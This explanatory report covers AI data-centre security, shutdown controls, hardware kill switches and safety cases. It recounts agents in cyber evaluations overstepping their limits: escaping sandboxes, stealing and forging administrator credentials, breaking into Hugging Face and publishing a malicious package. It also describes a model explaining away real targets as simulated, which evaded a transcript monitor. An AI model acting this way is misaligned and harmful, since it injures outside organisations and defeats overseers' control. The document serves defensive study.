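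**Suppliers.** An attacker can tamper with equipment before it reaches the guarded building. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich include chips, cables, cooling and power systems among the possible targets. The SL5 standard calls for inspecting critical parts with techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests, and for checking a sample of accelerators to confirm that their security features work. Connections between sites need two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. This kind of duplication is harder for AI chips because few companies make them and buyers have little bargaining power.

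Software and data can carry attacks too. Guo and Tomlinson cite a malicious package that attackers slipped into the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, in December 2022. The SL5 standard requires operators to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for attempts to corrupt or manipulate a model. According to the standard, nobody can yet do this screening reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

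NIST's draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, is closer to ordinary practice. They divide a data centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. They focus mostly on the gateway that receives users' requests, where they recommend logging requests and answers to help detect distillation. They mention that high-security sites can limit the rate of data flowing in and out, but don't say what the limit should be. The draft is useful for operators who want to know where to start, but it doesn't define a level of protection that a developer could claim to meet.

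### Cost, lead time and lost work

Some protections have to be planned before construction begins. A chipmaker needs to know which security features a buyer wants before it finalises a design, and new features take years to develop. Shielding is easier to build into a wall than to add around thousands of working machines. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich argue that including security from the outset costs less than retrofitting it, and that the current building boom makes the decision urgent.

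The SL5 Task Force therefore wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but doesn't ask them to adopt the whole standard now. Its goal is for them to be able to turn on the full protections within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's description of the project, gives this target as three to six months. It also says that on the present course, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

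The biggest drawback of these restrictions may be slower research. Engineers can't type code directly into a weight enclave to try out an idea, because every program has to be tested and signed first. Training one model across several sites is even harder. A trillion-parameter model can produce about two terabytes of updates each time the sites synchronise, which would take 185 days to send at 1 Mbit/s. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that couriers could carry the updates on disks once a day, but call the idea speculative. A developer that accepted these restrictions when its rivals didn't could fall behind them.

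Companies also have a reason to spend too little on security, because a stolen model could harm other companies and national security, not only its developer. NIST's draft is voluntary for private companies. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein expects that the final version could enter government purchasing rules and contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. That would give suppliers a commercial reason to comply and put competitors for the same contracts under the same restrictions.

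Formal verification now takes less expert work because AI models can write machine-checkable proofs. Proving the security of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took experts 20 person-years. A proof can be narrow, and might show that a program can't crash with a memory error but not that it keeps the weights secret. A secure data centre would need proofs about hardware and about the movement of data between zones, and experts would still have to decide what to prove. But if AI can do most of the proving, more developers could use verified parts in systems that change too often for proofs that take years of expert work.

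A sensible developer would start with the measures that interfere least with its work. It can already cap traffic from weight storage and research clusters and require two people to approve access to the weights. It should also ask chipmakers for the security features it wants and reserve space for shielded rooms in new buildings, since both are hard to add later. The full restrictions make most sense for a model that the developer doesn't need to offer to the public, especially if its theft would do more harm than a delay in using it.

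## Stopping and confining a deployed model

Limits on outbound data can keep a model's weights inside a data centre, but the model can still do harm from there, for example by attacking other computers. The operator then needs to stop the model or restrict what it can reach, using controls that work whatever the model does.

A model acting as an agent, which carries out long tasks with software tools, usually relies on two sets of machines. GPUs run the model, and a separate sandbox runs the commands it writes. Shutting down the GPUs prevents new commands, and shutting down the sandbox prevents commands from running there. Neither step undoes what earlier commands did, and programs the model has started on other machines can keep running.

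### What each control can stop

| Control | Who can use it | When it takes effect | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the power | The data centre's owner | Within seconds | Copies at other sites, files on disk |
| Cut the network | Whoever runs the firewalls and switches | Within seconds | Machines on the same side of the cut |
| Withdraw the decryption key | Administrators of the key management service | When a server next loads the weights | Running copies, weights already decrypted |
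| Cap computing time | Whoever runs the scheduler | When the job reaches the cap | Harm done earlier, new jobs |
| Deny outside connections | The network's administrators | In advance | Approved services with connections of their own |
| Deny administrative rights | Administrators of the login system | In advance, or at the next login | Access tokens already issued, accounts the model has created |

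A developer who rents servers can shut down its own virtual machines through the cloud's control plane, but only the owner of the building can cut the power. Cutting the power erases the weights from GPU memory but leaves the encrypted copy on disk. Cloud software often restarts failed services automatically, so the operator also has to turn off automatic restarts, or the model may start again on another machine.

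Withdrawing the decryption key doesn't stop a running model, because the GPUs already hold the decrypted weights. It's more useful for keeping a stopped model from restarting. The developer also has to track down backups, since anyone who kept both an old copy of the encrypted weights and its key can still decrypt them.

A cap on computing time works even if nobody has noticed a problem. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives some evidence that a cap would help. It describes agents taking ExploitGym, a test that required them to exploit software flaws. The longer the agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the improvised message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A cap would have ended many of the attempts at these tasks, but OpenAI had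 allowed so much computing time because it wanted to measure the models' maximum ability.

Administrative rights are hard to take back once a model has them. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login for its internal package service, and agents used it to obtain an administrator's credentials. Staff later removed the shared login and rebuilt the service, but agents found other ways in. The agents also left behind material for forging credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found this material and used it to regain administrator access.

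### Halting a model that the host can't read

Confidential computing protects confidentiality and integrity but not availability, so a host that can't read a model's weights or users' prompts can still stop the model.

The hypervisor still controls when a confidential VM gets processor time, and the host supplies its electricity, network connection and GPUs. A VM without processor time can't execute instructions, so no code inside it can prevent a shutdown.

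Suppose a cloud company hosts the lawyer's chat assistant in a confidential VM and discovers that the VM is attacking other networks. The company can't read the contract or the model's reasoning, but it can see which VM the traffic comes from, so it blocks the connection and stops the VM. The lawyer loses the summary, but the contract stays secret because the VM's memory remains encrypted and the GPU wipes its own memory.

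A developer can therefore claim that the host can't read the model but can stop it. However, the host can't tell which request caused the trouble, so it has to interrupt every customer whose work is in that VM. Stopping the VM also destroys any evidence held only in its memory, so investigators depend on logs the VM has already sent elsewhere.

A hostile host can use the same power to disable safety measures. If the safety monitor and the model run in separate VMs, the host could stop the monitor and leave the model running. The developer can prevent this by programming the model's VM to stop when it no longer receives fresh, signed messages from the monitor, but a fault in the monitor would then interrupt the service too.

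The argument also assumes that the model hasn't taken over the host. A model with administrative control of a cluster, as OpenAI's models had in July, can start VMs as well as stop them. The control for halting a model is more dependable if it's on a system that the model's machines can't reach.

### How long it took OpenAI to stop one model

OpenAI owned the models in the July incident and ran the systems they worked on, yet it took weeks to stop them. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service to pass messages, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue.

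On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, staff found signs that someone had taken it over, and they disconnected it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

The alert that led to the shutdown came on 19 July. Over the next day or so, OpenAI stopped the evaluation, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and sharply reduced outbound traffic. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked its weights. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the main research model was deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. The next day, staff found another version from the same family, with little traffic, and shut that down too.

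Most of the delay came from deciding to stop and from finding every copy. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company by model or task, and to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert. It plans to specify who may pause a model and who may approve its return.

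A public service is harder to stop than an internal experiment, because copies may be running in several companies' data centres and many customers may depend on them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't stop the copies that others have downloaded.

### Tests that were open to the internet

Unlike OpenAI's models, which had to break out of their test environment, some of Anthropic's models were tested in an environment that was already open to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests built by an outside company, Irregular, in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

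In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, collected credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to gain further access. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

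Anthropic discovered all this only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search the records of 141,006 test runs. It began the search and halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

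The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related incident, but it had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber test, ten of which included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

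AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every model run and isolated the machines. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

### Which measures would have helped

Blocking outside connections would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, as the company concludes. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, which was wrong. It now asks outside testers to allow connections only to the model's API by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. Trying to open a public web page from the sandbox is an easy basic check.

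Anthropic has also set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. That wouldn't have prevented these incidents, because the open connections were in a partner's environment. A developer's safeguards need to cover everywhere its models can act, including systems run by contractors.

A complete block would have prevented AISI's incident too, but the agents would have needed another way to get their tools. AISI is now building finer network controls into its cyber tests. These controls should prevent approved services from forwarding arbitrary requests, because OpenAI's models reached the internet through a package service that was also a limited, approved route for software.

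Monitoring that can interrupt a run would have been the next best defence. Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even an alarm that came hours late could have limited the damage in some of them. Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. That reasoning would not affect a firewall, which filters traffic by destination.

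Confidential computing and encrypted weights were irrelevant to these incidents, because nobody was trying to steal the model or read its data. Attestation would have confirmed that the approved model was running, but it would have revealed the open connection only if the measurements included the network settings. Bandwidth caps wouldn't have helped much either, because a malicious package can be as small as a stolen password or key.

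An emergency switch would have helped AISI and OpenAI once they understood their alerts, but not Anthropic, which had no alert during the attacks.

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It withdrew that judgement in its September assessment because the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Newer models may behave better, but a 30% rate is still far too high for an operator to run them without a closed network.

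### Shut-off switches and watchdog chips

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants some of these controls built into the hardware. According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Ho told a conference that most safety work is done in software and assumes that the hardware is secure and that someone can switch it off. OpenAI's proposals include real-time kill switches in AI clusters, telemetry that detects abnormal behaviour, and protected paths for running code in processors and accelerators.

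A switch in separate hardware would still work if a model had taken over the operating system. Telemetry is harder to use because a GPU's power draw or network traffic might show that a job is unusual but not that it is harmful. Telemetry could also conflict with privacy, which is why NVIDIA's confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters. Ho's proposals, as TechRadar describes them, don't specify who would control the switch or what would trigger it.

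On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, which has two main parts. One is OpenShell, open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox and controls which files, networks and credentials it can use. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* reports that OpenShell permits nothing by default, and that its rules sit outside the agent, so nobody can turn them off by prompting the agent.

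The other part, Sentry, is a watchdog that runs on a separate chip, a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU). Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's reference design puts this chip on the path between an agent and its model. NVIDIA says Sentry can cut off an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its boundary. An on-call engineer would take far longer. Because Sentry runs on a separate chip, an agent that takes over its own server doesn't automatically control Sentry.

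The platform enforces whatever boundary the operator sets. In Anthropic's tests, OpenShell's default would have kept the internet closed unless someone had written a rule to open it. If the same misunderstanding had produced such a rule, Sentry would have enforced the wrong boundary. Sentry might also miss misuse of an approved service, as in OpenAI's incident. And if an agent's traffic is encrypted all the way to a confidential VM, a watchdog outside that VM would see the traffic's destination but not its contents.

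A watchdog chip is also a new target for attackers, and Lyakhov had already found a way past the start-up checks on the previous model, BlueField-3. An attacker who took over Sentry might be able to silence it or use it to shut down healthy services. False alarms could also shut down healthy services, because a faulty rule that acts in milliseconds could stop thousands of agents before anyone could intervene.

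### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Operators can use all of these controls on their own machines, but an operator that doesn't want to stop can leave them off. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), in which chips would enforce agreed rules even against their owner. The proposal is mainly intended to support international agreements on AI.

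Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second, secure processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through the secure processor, which could block or encrypt them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secrets and permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses. Putting the memory inside the enclosure should also keep out devices like the one used in TEE.fail.

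The secure processor could require an unexpired licence for computations of a certain size. It could also encrypt a model's weights so that they run only on other flexHEG chips, which would let a stop order cover copies moved to another data centre. The order would still not cover weights that had ever existed unencrypted on ordinary machines.

To keep the rules current, the chip would stop working unless its owner installed regular updates, perhaps every three months. The interval determines both how fast a stop takes effect and how much damage an outage does. Suppose that each chip renews its permission only when the old one expires, that the expiry times are evenly spread, and that the service issuing permissions fails for 12 hours:

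| Renewal interval | Longest a chip can run after a stop order | Chips halted by the outage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | All |
| 1 day | 1 day | Half |
| 90 days | 90 days | About 0.6% |

Chips that renewed early could survive short outages, but an interval of months is still far too slow for an emergency like OpenAI's.

Whoever issues the updates could also misuse them, for example to shut down a rival country's data centres. Petrie and colleagues propose that every update should need signatures from a set number of authorised parties. If *k* of *n* parties must sign, then

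parties needed to impose a rule = *k*

parties needed to block every update = *n* − *k* + 1

With seven parties and a threshold of five, any five can impose a rule, but any three can eventually stop every chip by refusing to sign anything. Lowering the threshold to three raises the number of refusals needed to stop the chips to five, but lets any three parties impose a new rule. With *n* parties, the number needed to impose a rule and the number needed to stop the chips always add up to *n* + 1, so making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier.

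To avoid this problem, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting any chip return permanently to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. Nobody could then disable the chips by withholding updates. But this option would make flexHEG less effective at stopping a deployed model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Eight of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs have enough memory for a trillion-parameter model, so a limit that prevented large training runs might still let an owner keep running a model after being ordered to stop.

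The proposal also addresses the fear of a hidden back door. The design would be open source, and the chips could work without any connection to a regulator, so owners could check that the chips weren't transmitting information about them. Reliability is harder to judge. A sensor that registered vibration or a power surge as tampering would destroy a working chip, and a fault shared by a whole batch could destroy many at once.

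In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible but unsure how secure it could be, and they expected development to take several years. They were building a prototype from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, but this prototype wasn't meant to meet the full security requirements.

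## Security evidence in safety frameworks and safety cases

An operator also has to convince other people that it can protect, check and stop a model. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases are established practice in industries such as nuclear power, but AI developers have only begun to write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges the difficulty of matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's first guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and not the finished service.

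### Four security claims about one service

Suppose a developer runs the lawyer's chat assistant in a rented data centre and wants to argue that nobody can use the model except through a service that the developer has tested and filtered and can shut down. The argument needs four claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Assumption behind the evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
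| Nobody has stolen the weights | Logs of key use and outbound traffic, and simulated thefts that staff detected | A real theft would leave a trace in the same places | A decryption nobody can explain, or a copy running elsewhere |
| The tested model is the one served | Signed weights, attestation reports, and recomputed answers | The reports are genuine and cover every setting that matters | An answer the tested model would almost never give |
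| The safeguards lie on every route to the model | A list of all routes, and test requests sent along each | The list is complete | One route that answers a request the filters should block |
| The operator can stop the model | Timed drills that halt every copy | Staff know where every copy is, and the model can't reach the controls | A copy that is still running after a drill |

Logs contain only what someone set them up to record, so a developer needs more than logs to show that its model weights haven't been stolen. Anthropic's October 2024 security plans included decoys such as fake model weights. No employee has a reason to open a decoy, so any access to one is suspicious. But a thief who knows where the real weights are won't touch the decoys. Unusual access is also easier to spot when fewer accounts can reach the weights. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber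 incidents* lists a reduction in the number of these accounts among the company's changes after its test incidents.

Developers are starting to collect direct evidence for the claim about the tested model. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, that it had built a prototype that runs on its production service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one very rare and harmless fault. Nobody had planted the fault, so finding it is modest evidence that the signing works, but it doesn't show that the filters were running.

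The claim about safeguards is easy to defeat because it covers every route to the model, so one unfiltered route is enough to disprove it. The contractors who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without its biology filters needed only one API key, and tests of the ordinary chat service would not have revealed the problem. Releasing the decryption key only to servers that contain the filters would make a forgotten route less dangerous, as long as attestation also covers the setting that turns the filters on.

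According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), OpenAI says its Control Room system can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is built into the inference infrastructure, so research teams don't each have to write their own. At 50 tokens a second, a model could still write 1,750 tokens in that time. The 35 seconds also excludes any delay before the order is given, which was most of the delay in July. Because the figure is for research workloads, a developer would need separate drills for a public service spread over several companies' data centres.

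The four claims are less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. The claims can also fail together, because a forged attestation report, like those in TEE.fail, would undermine the evidence about theft, the tested model and the filters at once. If someone steals the weights, the other three claims may still hold for the developer's service, but they don't apply to the stolen copy.

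### Why good behaviour needs separate evidence

All four claims could be true of a model that deceives its users or attacks other companies' systems. A fifth claim, that the model behaves well, needs evidence about the model itself, such as tests, records of its use, details of its training, and attempts to interpret its internal calculations.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes such an argument about misaligned models in high-stakes settings, using eight main claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment had gone unnoticed, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report includes weight security, along with sandboxes and code review, among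 the measures that block harmful actions. Weight security limits the damage a badly behaved model could do, but it isn't evidence that the model behaves well.

Behavioural evidence is less reliable if a model can detect a test, because it may then behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic acknowledges that this may be more common than it believes. A hash of the weights avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

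OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. As models gain broader access in deployment, alignment and system-level controls become more important. A safety case for a public service therefore depends more on behavioural evidence than one for an isolated research cluster does, although that evidence is harder to verify.

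### What the developers promise at each capability level

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a framework that links safeguards to what a model can do.

| Developer | Model capability | Security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Current ASL-3 protections or better |
| Anthropic | Replaces scarce experts in creating novel weapons | ASL-3 protections for more uses, with roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry |
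| Anthropic | Automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Research into extreme security and monitoring of all AI development, with roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind | Adds to the risk of severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2+ recommended |
| Google DeepMind | Has substantially accelerated AI development | SL3 recommended |
| Google DeepMind | Can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams | SL4 recommended, if the whole field adopts it |
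| OpenAI | "High" | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI | "Critical" | Sufficient safeguards during development too |

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry, and SL4 appears only in the recommendations. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

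That reasoning is stronger for misuse than for theft. Someone who wants help with a weapon can go to whichever company has the weakest filters, but a state that wants the most capable model has to steal it from the company that has it. That company's security therefore matters whatever its rivals do.

In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Under its own recommendation, the industry should now protect such models at roughly SL4.

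Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines SL2+ as RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The extra measures may include background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google DeepMind acknowledges that states might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but thinks automated defence would limit the harm and stricter security would slow innovation too much.

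These levels are less firm than they look. Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures RAND lists, so its SL3 isn't necessarily the same as RAND's. Google DeepMind can also accept a lower level if it considers the security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. This is sensible if an equally capable model is already free to download. But if every company used its rivals as the benchmark, they could all justify weak security by pointing to one company that had it.

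OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the High and Critical thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity, which means that, with suitable tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. By then, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

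OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, gives more detail about weight protection. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and limits the rate of access through internal interfaces. The framework does not tie these measures to a RAND level. Encryption in storage and in transit also does not show whether the weights are protected while the model is running.

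### How secure the laboratories are now

Public estimates of the developers' actual levels are informal. In a May 2025 conference talk, *Security*, SL5 Task Force co-lead Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while some were much lower and a few advanced ones might have begun on parts of SL4. The Financial Times' sources put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December 2026. If both estimates are right, the two companies have gained perhaps one level in 18 months and are still about one level below what Anthropic recommends.

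Anthropic is still adding protections and aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. That target could be met with some improvements unfinished, although Anthropic describes security as depending on the weakest link. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon.

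*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights. The company has also set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay is good evidence of effort, because the company gave up time in a close race. The number of fixes is harder to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

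### The dispute over cloud insiders

The safety case for a rented data centre also depends on whom the developer counts as an attacker. In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote defining the scope of its ASL-3 security standard. According to Anthropic, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

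Critics asked how this applied to the cloud companies that run Claude. One imagined a senior Amazon executive going to an inference server and manipulating the hardware to copy the weights from memory. The critic's main complaint was that Anthropic wasn't providing the protection from most attackers that its policy promised, rather than that its defences were weak.

An Anthropic employee replied that they personally thought the company was highly protected against the groups the standard covers. They believed these groups included employees of partner companies who can physically reach the machines but aren't authorised to access the weights. They said Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone outside the standard's scope as a security incident. They also said they didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

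Another participant defended the arrangement. They believed that the weights ran in a TEE inside guarded buildings, and pointed out that the same cloud companies host classified US government systems. The critic replied that Claude runs in ordinary data centres, not in the ones built for classified work.

TEE.fail and DDRop support the critic's technical point, since a cloud company has the access that both attacks need. Some of the chips Anthropic uses also have no confidential mode. But no public evidence suggests that a cloud insider has stolen Claude's weights. Anthropic hasn't published how many people at those companies have authorised access, and the critic guessed tens or perhaps hundreds.

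The dispute still matters because Anthropic promises in its current policy to maintain the ASL-3 protections. In October 2026, the company added goals for the security of the underlying platform and the physical security of data centres, as it builds its own sites and runs more of its software directly on rented machines. This shift in infrastructure could make it less reliant on cloud providers' staff, but would make it more reliant on its own employees.

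### What outside reviewers check

OpenAI's security programme undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits and has ISO 27001 certification. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an outside accountant examines whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a system for managing security risks. Both help guard against ordinary neglect, but neither shows which attackers could steal a model's weights. OpenAI also uses penetration tests, in which testers try to break into its systems, but its framework doesn't report the results.

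About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance with its policy. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer would check, for example, whether Anthropic published a report on time, but not whether the security measures described in the report would prevent theft.

Anthropic must also give an outside reviewer a nearly unredacted copy of a risk report if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The reviewer can have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish disagreements. This review could produce much stronger evidence about security than a certificate if the reviewer has enough security expertise, but the policy requires experience in evaluating dangerous capabilities,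 which is a different skill.

Google DeepMind relies more on its own judgement. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes the higher SL2+ standard but criticises the framework's limited external accountability.

OpenAI has gone further in giving outsiders access, though not mainly to check weight security. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The four organisations can use some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code and monitoring systems. Their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo's work bears on the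 claim about behaviour, and partly on the claims about safeguards and stopping.

### Legal and voluntary duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. They must also report serious security breaches, including theft of the model's weights, within five days of learning of them.

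The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The word "adequate" is open to interpretation, but the code requires a company to name the attackers it is defending against, as a safety case must.

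California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum security level, so a developer could comply with a modest plan if it described the plan honestly and carried it out.

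SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. The policy framework that Anthropic proposed in June would make the theft itself reportable. This is a better rule because the harm from stolen weights may come long after the theft and be hard to trace to it.

At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know the standards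 they will be audited against. OpenAI says its four assessors are part of how it is meeting its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds that plausible, but argues that the assessors' access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised on 12 September.

### Secret details, paper audits and undetected thefts

A developer has good reason to keep some security details secret, because a full description would help an attacker plan. But outsiders can't judge a control from its name, and Anthropic's August report doesn't specify which of its ten named controls have serious caveats. A reviewer with full access can help if the company lets them publish a clear conclusion. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. It can't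 publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

A procedural audit can also approve a control that doesn't work. OpenAI's governance framework, published before the July incident, said that models ran in sandboxes with restricted outbound connections by default. The package service was one of the connections OpenAI had allowed, so an auditor comparing the system with the policy might have approved it. Someone trying to escape from the sandbox would have been more likely to find the flaw.

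OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes and contact agents they should be isolated from. Such tests can miss flaws too, so passing them is evidence only about the kinds of attack someone tried. ITHome reports that on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through misconfigured DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

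Thefts that nobody detects are the hardest problem for a safety case. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability *p* that someone has stolen its weights in the past year, and that its monitoring would detect a theft with probability *d*. If the year passes without an alert, then

probability of an undetected theft = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With a starting probability of 10%, the result depends heavily on the monitoring:

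| Chance of detecting a theft | Chance that one happened, given no alert |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

A year without alerts therefore provides almost no evidence if the monitoring is poor. The developer can estimate *d* by hiring people to simulate thefts. If staff detected all 20 independent attempts, the developer could be 95% confident that they would detect at least 86% of similar ones. Most developers could afford such a test, and an outsider would learn more from its result than from a certificate.

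The estimate applies only to attackers like the testers. A state has more ways to break in, and it can run the stolen model in secret so that no copy appears in public. A developer should therefore replace "nobody has stolen the weights" with a narrower claim that specifies the attackers, the period and the tests. For example, the developer might say that a criminal group would probably have failed to steal the weights in the past year, but that it can't say the same about a state.
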